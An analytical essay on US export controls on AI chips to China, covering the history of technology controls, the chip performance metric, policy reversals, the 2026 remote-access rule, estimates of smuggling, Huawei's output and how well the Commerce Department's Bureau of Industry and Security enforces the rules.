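In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine delivered computer-controlled milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state firm, supplied the controllers. The companies described the equipment in their export papers as simpler models that the rules allowed. The machines could shape large propellers very precisely, which makes a submarine quieter. CoCom learned of the sale only in late 1985, from an employee of a trading company involved in it. Japan's government at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denials and investigated seriously only under American pressure. In 1987, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and Congress later banned imports from both companies for three years.

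Nobody knows how much the machines helped the Soviet navy. Its submarines were already getting quieter before the machines could have made much difference, and a spy ring in the US Navy had already told Moscow how easily the Americans could hear Soviet submarines.

CoCom closed in 1994, after its main target had disappeared. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996 with a larger membership, now 42 states, and weaker rules. Members exchange information about some of their sales and refusals, but none can veto another's exports. Adding an item to the shared list still requires consensus, so Russia, which is a member, can block additions. China is not a member. The arrangement could not have produced strict controls on chip exports to China, so the United States acted largely alone.

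American export controls can apply to chips made abroad. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, is based in California, but TSMC makes most of its chips in Taiwan. Under the "foreign direct product" rule, the United States claims authority over foreign-made goods if certain American technology helped to make them, which covers practically every advanced chip. The United States still needed help to control the machines that make chips, because the most important ones come from the Netherlands and Japan. Both countries tightened their own controls in 2023.

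### The first chip rules and how they measure power

The Biden administration began restricting exports of AI chips to China in October 2022. In a later rule, reproduced by FR Tracker, the government gave reasons that include China's pursuit of AI for mass surveillance and intelligent weapons. At first a chip needed a licence only if it was both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as its best chips but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 the government dropped the connection-speed test. It also extended the controls to Chinese companies' operations abroad and to more than 40 other countries, to make it harder to divert chips to China.

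Since then the rules have relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works with. A chip can usually do about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying by bit length stops a manufacturer from changing the score by choosing a different format. An Nvidia H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832 (1,979 × 8). Manufacturers often advertise twice as many operations by assuming that the chip can skip many of the zeros in its calculations, but the rules don't count the extra operations.

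| Nvidia chip | Trillions of 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory speed (terabytes per second) | Chips that add up to 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 2.0 | 2,404 |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 5,068 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.4 | 758 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4.8 | 758 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8.0 | 333 |

From 2023, any data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more needed an export licence. Some chips with a lower TPP also needed one if their performance was high relative to their area. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold for chips of its kind.

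The H20 also shows that TPP leaves out memory speed. It calculates at about 15 percent of the H100's speed but reads from memory faster. Training a model depends heavily on calculation, whereas a chip running a finished model to answer users' questions often spends much of its time fetching the model's weights from memory. The H20 was therefore a poor chip for training but quite a good one for running finished models.

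### Reversals under two presidents

A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration tried to control AI chip sales worldwide. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) let close allies buy almost freely, capped what most other countries could buy and kept the ban on China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The list of favoured countries that JD Supra reproduces includes Germany and Japan but omits Poland, a NATO member. Exporters had 120 days to comply with most of the rule. Industry and several partner governments protested, and in May 2025, just before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

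The same administration had just tightened the rules for China. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, which in practice stopped sales. By then China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, with the combined computing power of about 220,000 H100s, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. In July the administration reversed itself, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a deal over rare-earth magnets. China then restricted H20 imports.

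On 8 December 2025 President Trump went further and approved sales to China of the H200, which McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, calls the most powerful AI chip ever approved for the country. The following month, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms. Officials had previously refused almost all such applications, but would now review them case by case if the chip had a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These limits admit the H200 but exclude the B200.

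The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay deliveries to American customers, and that total shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of the total shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* also reports a 25 percent tariff, which is hard to explain on security grounds because it does not reduce any danger the chips would pose to the United States in Chinese hands.

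### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could still rent the chips they were barred from buying. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia's best chips and legally rent them to a company in Beijing. By August 2026, BIS was mapping this trade (Stanciuc 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). This followed the release of Kimi K3, a strong model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

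On 16 November 2026 BIS issued an interim final rule to stop such rentals. It took effect three days later, before any public comment. Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold equals about 760 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758).

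The threshold is low by the standards of AI developers. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* puts the number of chips needed to train GPT-4 at about 25,000. If these were A100s, as people in the industry widely believe, their total TPP was about 125 million, ten times the threshold. A Chinese company using a cluster just below the limit would need roughly ten times as long to repeat the training, and the leading models of 2026 took far more computing than GPT-4.

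Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how the rule addresses some obvious loopholes. Data centres that share work over a network count as a single data centre. An owner who later switches from permitted customers to Chinese ones also needs a licence, even if the owner had nothing to do with the original export. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are exempt. The rule also formally repeals most of the January 2025 framework, including its control on model weights.

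A second part requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the rule classifies as having a higher risk of diversion. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Commerce may also punish countries that tolerate evasion, including with import restrictions (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). So a country can lose unrestricted access to chips because of what its companies' customers do, whatever its form of government.

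BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. This is very unusual, since BIS has to administer it. The agency's staff and budget will matter at least as much as the rule's wording, because administering it requires finding out who rents what in data centres on several continents.

Some gaps remain. A Chinese company could apparently rent from several unconnected data centres, each below the threshold. This would be awkward for training a large model, which requires fast links between chips, but adequate for serving customers. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that Chinese companies can also legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Still, the first effects were large. The analysis cites reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop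 shipping AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries, that banks suspended loans for related projects, and that data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips.

### How many chips China obtained illegally

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers estimate the total from the cases they know about. Epoch AI made two estimates, one from chips leaving the legitimate supply chain and one from chips on sale in China. It expressed both in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power.

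For the first estimate, Epoch AI collected every allegation of diverted or missing chips it could find in indictments and news reports from 2024 and 2025, which totaled about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total to account for false allegations and shipments that never reached China, then divided the result by its estimate of the share of smuggling that is discovered. Its best guess for that share was about 25 percent, based partly on research into how often authorities discover tax evasion and corporate fraud.

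The estimated total depends heavily on the share of chips that investigators are assumed to have found. For example, if 150,000 of the known H100-equivalents actually reached China and these were a quarter of the total, the total would be 600,000. It would be 1.5 million if investigators had found only a tenth, and fewer than 190,000 if they had found 80 percent.

Two of the known cases, involving the server maker Super Micro and the Singaporean company Megaspeed, account for almost nine-tenths of the 282,000. Nvidia has since said that it found substantially all of Megaspeed's missing chips. If so, the known allegations would total about 171,000.

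For the second estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. Reporters for American newspapers found between 70 and 100 dealers in 2024. Epoch AI assumed that most of them sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, then added chips for buyers who arranged their own imports.

| Method | Central estimate (H100-equivalents through 2025) | 90 percent range |
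|---|---|---|
| Chips diverted from suppliers | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Chips resold in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories. If it also obtained 660,000 through smuggling, the central estimate, smuggled chips would make up about 35 percent of its total (660,000 ÷ 1.86 million). The share would be about 19 percent under the low estimate and 57 percent under the high one, so smuggling could have been a useful supplement or China's main source of AI chips.

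Other researchers reached similar figures, but these confirm less than independent estimates would. CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought around 140,000 chips into China in 2024, drawing partly on 132 Chinese online listings whose stock figures it considered unreliable. Epoch AI based much of its resale estimate on the CNAS method. An estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents from ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, started from the CNAS figure for 2024. All three estimates would be wrong if the Chinese market differed greatly from what CNAS assumed.

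Trade statistics offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*). Nanos and colleagues find that China reports 75 times as much server value coming from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. The figures differ because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it went first, so many servers must have reached China through other countries. Most kinds of server are legal to sell in China, but those coming through Indonesia and Malaysia had an average price of $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests that many contained AI chips.

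Nanos and colleagues conclude that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power in total have ended up in China. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server's power, that would be around a million chips. They rely partly on private data that their firm sells and outsiders can't check.

China may have gained more computing power by renting chips than by smuggling them. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report of a South China Morning Post story, puts China's remote access to foreign chips at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and gives a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast appeared three weeks before the new American rule. Grunewald estimates in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) that smuggled and rented chips together provide almost half of China's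 AI compute.

### Prosecutions and Huang's testimony

The largest prosecution began in March 2026, when the US Justice Department charged a co-founder of Super Micro and others with diverting servers to China. Prosecutors say a front company received $2.5 billion worth of servers and that most went on to China, though the indictment specifies only $510 million worth that arrived. Grunewald adds that the reported buyer, a firm in Bangkok, would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity to use them all, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. An exporter that had asked where the servers would be installed might have become suspicious.

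Courts have so far confirmed much less than prosecutors and journalists allege. In the Hao Global case, a plea agreement covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. The head of Aperia, an official Nvidia partner in Singapore, has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation. Megaspeed, which imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, also denies smuggling. Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of those chips when it first checked. It later said it had found nearly all the others but gave no count. Chips with reliable built-in location reporting might settle such disputes.

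For years Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was no evidence of AI chip smuggling. Huang resigned in November 2026 over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence, a suspicion he disputes. Nvidia's board reinstated him less than two weeks later. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, he testified that he now believes computers containing Nvidia chips are being smuggled, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

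Huang had commercial reasons to deny smuggling, so his change of mind is good evidence that it exists, but does little to establish its scale. He also said Nvidia had obeyed the export rules. According to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company.

### China's own chips

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Its revenue from them grew from $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to Futurum's *Escape Velocity*. Park's *The Great Decoupling* reports a forecast by the research firm Bernstein that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market will fall from 39 percent in 2024 to 8 percent in 2026, while Huawei's will reach about half. Such forecasts probably leave out most smuggled and rented chips, so Chinese developers depend on Nvidia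 more than the percentages suggest.

Half of the Chinese market is also a small share of world production. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) attributes the gap to Huawei's chips being both weaker and fewer.

The immediate shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, make nearly all of it, and the United States has restricted its export to China since December 2024. Huawei has been using up its stocks of foreign-made memory. If it had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

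Some of Huawei's growth also relied on foreign manufacturing. Futurum lists both TSMC and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, as manufacturers of the processor in Huawei's Ascend 910C, even though TSMC is barred from making such chips for Huawei. The November 2026 rule also tightens the checks that chip factories must make on their customers.

Satellite pictures show the same gap in computing power. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres, yet it has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*). China doesn't lack buildings or electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China, against 56 in the United States.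 But Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 10 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to China and 72 percent to the United States. The two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, because many data centres do no AI work, but they suggest that China has far more data-centre capacity than AI chips to fill it.

### The gap between models

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than the difference in chips would suggest. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the American lead at three to six months and thinks the November 2026 restrictions could extend it to nine.

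A rough calculation shows how small this is. Suppose the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves every T months as methods improve. A developer with R times less computing power than the leader, but the same methods, can match the leader's present model after

delay = T × log₂(R)

Suppose a leader has seven times as much compute as its rival, roughly the ratio between the American and Chinese shares of AI compute. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every six months, the rival is delayed by about 17 months. Doubling the leader's advantage to 14 times adds only another six months, and to gain six more, controls would have to halve the rival's relative supply again. Each halving would add a longer delay if methods improved more slowly, or if the leader found some that the rival couldn't copy.

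Several factors could explain why the observed lead is shorter than 17 months. The national totals leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and American chips are spread across many companies that use a large share of them to serve customers. Chinese developers have also trained models on the outputs of American ones (distillation), which saves much of the work of finding out what a good answer looks like. American companies moved to block distillation, also in November 2026, so a widening gap in 2027 would not show which of the two restrictions had caused it.

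Chip shortages may limit how widely Chinese companies can deploy their models more than they limit the models' quality. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Lower prices and Western companies' reluctance to send data to China explain some of the difference. But a company short of chips also has to choose between training its next model and serving more customers. If AI affects national power mainly through how widely people use it, limits on deployment could matter more than a few months' lead on tests.

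### What would have happened without the controls

It is hard to measure what the controls achieved because no one can observe how many chips China would have had without them. The rules also changed so often that none stayed in place long enough to be judged fairly. Chinese companies stockpiled chips and memory whenever they expected tighter rules, which made each restriction seem weaker at first than it was.

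China's government was trying to replace foreign chips long before the October 2022 export controls. It set up a large state investment fund for the industry in 2014, and the United States sanctioned Huawei in 2019. Some of Huawei's growth and some of the fall in demand for Nvidia's chips would have happened without the controls.

The H200 decision shows how easily forecasts can go wrong. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considered what would happen if China received 700,000 to 900,000 H200s or their equivalent, compared with about 390,000 that Huawei might make in 2026. That would have roughly tripled China's supply. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026, eleven months after the United States permitted sales. The American conditions slowed sales, and China, which had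 already restricted the H20, seems to have been wary of depending on the H200. We can't infer from these sales how many American chips China would have bought if the United States had never restricted them, because four years of controls had given Beijing good reason to distrust the supply.

Blocking chip sales can delay an AI model the following year, while blocking sales of chipmaking machines reduces the number of chips a factory can make several years later. The Netherlands has never let ASML, a Dutch company, sell China its extreme-ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits, and this still limits what Chinese factories can make. The evidence of an effect is better for the machine restrictions than for those on finished chips, because smugglers can hide chips in a suitcase, while these machines are the size of a bus and need ASML's engineers to keep them running.

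### Buying time or building a rival

Supporters of the controls argue that they are worth having even if China still gets some chips. Smuggled and rented chips cost more and arrive less predictably, and Nvidia can't openly help its customers use them. IFP, a Washington think tank, examined a proposal to sell China the B30A, a scaled-down version of one of Nvidia's best chips. It concluded that the sales would let Chinese laboratories build supercomputers as powerful as American ones at about 20 percent higher cost. If chips were scarce, sales to China would also leave fewer for everyone else.

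Huang and other critics think the controls speed up a rival's industry. They argue that a Chinese company that can buy Nvidia's chips has little reason to struggle with Huawei's, whose software is harder to use. If it can't buy Nvidia's, it will help Huawei fix the software, and its purchases will give Huawei money to design better chips. Nvidia meanwhile loses revenue that would have funded its research. Huang said in 2025 that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. Chris McGuire, who wrote *China's AI Chip Deficit*, disputed that claim in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. Both have a reason to defend their positions, since Huang's company sells chips and McGuire worked on technology at the National Security Council while the Biden administration was writing the controls.

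The production figures support McGuire about the present, since a company that makes a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia is far behind. Huang's argument is about the longer term, and it is more persuasive for software than for hardware. Chinese engineers can improve software by using it, but Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* identifies chipmaking equipment as a separate bottleneck, which customer demand alone won't remove. A government that accepted both points might strictly restrict chipmaking equipment and memory while allowing sales of some finished chips. The United States did roughly this when it approved sales of the H200.

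Controls can also serve as leverage. China might accept limits on AI, or concede something in another dispute, if the United States agreed to lift them. But a government that trades a control away no longer gains time from it. When the United States let H20 sales to China resume in July 2025, the decision helped to secure supplies of magnets, but it also restored China's access to a chip that Washington had called a security risk three months earlier. After several such reversals, other governments may reasonably question whether the United States restricts chips to make the world safer or to improve its bargaining position. A country that wanted to be trusted with control over AI would need to address that doubt.

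### China's controls on rare earths

China has also used export controls against the United States. It refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Several of them go into the strong magnets used in electric motors, missiles and hard drives. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced new tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. Within weeks, some car factories in Europe and the United States had to stop work for lack of parts.

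In October 2025 China copied the American approach more closely. It announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export certain products from their own countries if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 percent or more of the products' value. China would individually review applications connected with the most advanced chips or with AI with potential military uses. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. After he met Xi Jinping in South Korea at the end of that month, China suspended the new rules for a year. The United States suspended a rule that had extended its blacklist to listed companies' subsidiaries.

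Americans who called their chip controls a reasonable precaution described China's rules on rare earth exports as coercion, while Chinese officials defended their own rules as a precaution and called the American controls coercive. Rare earths are raw materials that every car company needs, while advanced AI chips have fewer buyers. But China also cited national security, and the metals do go into weapons. Neither government has offered to let anyone else judge its reasons.

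Rare earths also provide an older test of whether controls create competitors. In 2010 Chinese shipments to Japan stopped during a dispute over a ship collision near islands that both countries claim. In response, Japan lent money to an Australian mining company, built up stocks and found ways to use less. Fifteen years later, China still supplied about 60 percent of Japan's rare earths, down from about 90 percent. The US government was slower to respond and became the largest shareholder in America's main rare-earth mine only in 2025.

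## What enforcement agencies can do with the staff and money they have

The United States has rewritten its chip export rules repeatedly since 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has had to enforce every version with a few hundred people. An agency in this position has to know where the controlled items are, judge applications, catch and punish violations, keep secrets, and resist pressure from industry and from its own political superiors. Budgets and staff numbers help to explain how well it does the first few of these tasks. Auditors, testimony and journalists provide better evidence of how well it keeps secrets and resists pressure.

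### Money and people at BIS

BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, a 52 percent increase after inflation, according to *Export Controls* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress. The report found that 104 of the 182 posts BIS added went to a new office that guards American communications networks and vehicles against foreign technology. The unit that reviews export licences had 217 posts in 2013 and 218 in 2024, although the number of applications it processed rose by half. That was about 114 applications per post in 2013 (24,782 ÷ 217) and about 174 a decade later (37,943 ÷ 218).

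BIS also had no long-term staffing plan. It had prepared one in 2016 but stopped mentioning it in budget requests after 2017, and the employees who had worked on it had left by the time GAO asked. Officials said unpredictable funding discouraged them from planning more than a year ahead.

The events of 2025 support that excuse. In March the Trump administration froze $20 million of emergency money that Congress had given BIS. Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* quotes Democratic senators who put this at 10.5 percent of the agency's budget, which implies a total of about $190 million (20 ÷ 0.105). Two months later the administration asked for $303 million, which Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025) describes as 59 percent above the 2025 level. Congress approved much less. Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*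 (2026) explains that the administration has since asked for nearly twice the approved amount.

| Fiscal year | BIS budget | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | about $93 million | Approved |
| 2024 | about $190 million | Approved |
| 2025 | about $191 million | Approved, with $20 million frozen in March |
| 2026 | $235 million | Approved, after a request for $303 million |
| 2027 | $450 million | Requested |

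In November 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion. At that rate, it takes in BIS's annual budget in about four and a half hours. One-tenth of 1 percent of that quarter's revenue would increase BIS's budget by about half. The comparison gives an idea of how much money smugglers can make and how much a company can spend on lawyers and lobbyists. It doesn't show how many investigators BIS needs, because most of Nvidia's sales are legal and many never leave the United States.

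Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that its enforcement resources were "spread too thin". In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) lists $122 million and 299 posts for the enforcement unit in 2026 and requests $301 million and 669 posts for 2027. He has reason to stress the shortage because he is asking for money, but critics of the administration agree with him.

### Checking the buyers

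The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) learns the location of most goods from exporters' paperwork, and its officers visit some buyers to check whether the paperwork is true. Its *Annual Report to Congress* lists 1,840 of these checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025. Only 54 took place before BIS decided on a licence. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025, so it visited a buyer in advance for roughly one application in 565. Many applications concern well-known customers in friendly countries and don't need a visit, so the low number matters mainly for unfamiliar buyers.

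Officers posted at American embassies and consulates made about 88 percent of the checks. BIS had 12 such officers in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). That would be about 135 checks per officer each year, or nearly three a week, on goods ranging from machine tools to guns. The 2026 budget provides for 25 enforcement officials abroad, and Kessler wants 65. More officers won't necessarily mean better checks. GAO's *Export Controls*, a separate audit of firearms exports, found that limited training, potentially conflicting duties and gaps in staffing hampered the monitoring of buyers.

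In 2026 BIS approved a Chinese company called New Matrix to build Nvidia's H200 chips into servers. New York Times reporters then visited its registered address, in a new industrial park on the north-western edge of Beijing, and found an empty grey shell with wires hanging where the lights should have been (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026, *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi*, Turkish translation). The company was 17 months old, and the building's directory did not list it.

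*爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」* (彭, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the investigation, adds that Chinese company records link New Matrix's owners to a private equity fund that the United States blacklisted in 2024. Two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front for companies connected with the fund, but this is conjecture, and an empty office does not prove that anyone diverted chips. The newspaper had raised similar questions in September about Maginfra, another approved company.

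American officers need the Chinese government's cooperation to check a company in China, while the reporters could visit the building without it. But BIS could have found out without sending anyone to Beijing that the company was new and that its owners had ties to a blacklisted fund. It could then have asked for more evidence or refused approval. The approval therefore seems to have resulted more from poor judgement than from a shortage of inspectors, unless BIS had information about New Matrix that it has not made public.

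### Judging applications

BIS shares the review of sensitive applications with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Each can recommend approval or refusal, and if they disagree, the case goes to a committee of officials from the departments involved. Sharing the review brings in more expertise than BIS has on its own, as long as the departments see the same evidence.

The US Government Accountability Office found that the other departments reviewing export licence applications often lacked information held by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS writes reports on whether a foreign buyer is genuine but keeps them on a classified website that few people in those departments can open. Energy Department officials did not always know that a report existed. Officials sometimes recommended refusing an application only because the resulting dispute would require BIS to share more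 information. Defense Department officials also said BIS had removed agreed conditions from seven licences without telling them. BIS acknowledged doing so for five, saying the conditions repeated promises the exporter had already made or did not apply to the sale.

Reviews have also become slower, taking an average of 38 days in 2023, 60 in 2024 and 62 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came before BIS's current leaders took office, although Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026), compared the 2023 and 2025 figures in a letter blaming them. Their record on volume is worse. BIS processed about 20 percent fewer applications in 2025 than in 2023, though a 43-day government shutdown explains some of the drop.

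The official average probably understates the delays because it covers only applications BIS has finished processing. If 90 exporters get an answer in 40 days and another ten are still waiting after a year, the average is still 40 days. Companies surveyed for CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* reported much longer waits than BIS did, although many of them sold semiconductor products, which need closer review. In the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), only 30 percent of companies thought BIS largely or moderately kept to its own procedures and timetable, compared with 47 percent for the other export control agencies. The council represents companies that want to sell to China, so its members would probably complain about BIS even if it were careful rather than disorganised.

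Losing experienced staff has probably slowed BIS. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports turnover of nearly 20 percent at the agency. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) describes an exodus of specialists from Commerce and deep cuts at the National Security Council, which had led much of chip policy. A former official compared the result to building "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists". BIS has asked for 38 more posts in its licensing and supply-chain unit to hire engineers and other technical experts.

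A fast decision can also be a bad one. Kessler argues that the Biden administration rubber-stamped applications, including more than 2,100 for companies on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist. BIS approved only 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025. But The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals of these sensitive sales. Two of them said he had told staff to approve some exports over other departments' objections (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*).

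In July 2026, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of these chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). China's reluctance to import them limited the consequences of any mistakes. Warren's letter cites reports that Kessler delayed ordinary applications by demanding large numbers of documents. If both accounts are right, exporters were waiting partly because of his priorities, and hiring more reviewers would only partly reduce the delays.

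### Fines and prosecutions

Civil and criminal penalties in BIS enforcement cases rose from about $16 million to $324 million in 2025, and indictments rose from 112 to 162. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026).

A few large cases account for much of the penalty money. Cadence, an American company that makes chip design software, paid $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed in 2025. In 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over exports of chipmaking equipment, more than twice the previous year's civil total. Neither case involved finished AI chips, and nor did any of the first ten convictions listed in the BIS report, which included gun smuggling to Mexico, a scheme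 to ship stolen cars and the export of aircraft parts to Venezuela. BIS may therefore be getting better at enforcing the law in general without finding many more smuggled chips.

Judging agents by the fines they bring in could also steer them towards the wrong targets. They would have reason to pursue established American companies, which have money, keep records and will usually negotiate, rather than front companies in South-East Asia, which may have no assets left by the time investigators find them.

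For large sales, the maximum civil fine is generally twice the value of the goods. If an agency finds a quarter of illegal sales, which is Epoch AI's best guess for chip smuggling, and always imposes the maximum, the expected fine is half the value of each sale (0.25 × 2). That would deter a dealer who makes a 30 percent profit. If the agency finds only a tenth, the expected fine falls to 20 percent, which is less than the dealer's profit. The threat of prison adds to the deterrent (the defendants in the Super Micro case face up to 20 years each), but only for people whom American police can arrest.

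Preventing exporters' mistakes also takes staff. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) finds that government training and outreach for exporters have slowed while penalties have risen. But BIS answered 35,516 phone calls and emails from exporters in fiscal year 2025, about 15 percent more than the year before. The increase could reflect better service or more confusion among exporters.

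### The allegations against Commerce's leaders

In November 2026, former Commerce officials accused the department's leaders of failing to act on evidence of chip smuggling and described "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Lutnick, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026). On 3 December, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reported allegations that investigators looking into suspicious exports of Nvidia chips in 2025 became so frustrated with interference that they began taking cases to the FBI.

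Dozens of investigations "ground virtually to a halt", according to the December report quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). One former official told CBS that "cases died inside Commerce". Lutnick's spokesperson called the allegations "completely false", according to Raw Story's *Lutnick in hot water as new details emerge in Nvidia chip smuggling* (2026).

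BIS can cite the Super Micro prosecution, in which its agents helped to lead the investigation. That is good evidence against the claim that the department blocked every case, but we can infer little from it about dozens of others. The rise in penalties isn't conclusive either, since the big fines were for other kinds of export. Former officials may bear grudges, and outsiders can't easily question anonymous ones. But if investigators did hand cases to the FBI, there should be emails and case files that Congress or an inspector general could examine. Lutnick is due to testify about Nvidia on 17 December.

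The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General could investigate too, but it is small and has to cover everything from the census to weather forecasting. It has asked for about $40 million and 154 posts for 2027 (Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, 2026). Its independence is also limited, because a president can dismiss an inspector general, and President Trump removed more than a dozen from other departments and agencies in January 2025.

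Staff shortages are an even weaker explanation for the halt in additions to the Entity List. BIS added 465 names in 2023. According to Warren's letter of 29 July 2026, it had added none since 9 October 2025 and had reportedly declined to list more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks. The trade truce with China came at the end of October 2025, so the government most likely held back to avoid upsetting it. A government may reasonably value a truce more than a longer blacklist, but then it can't present the list as a purely technical judgement about danger.

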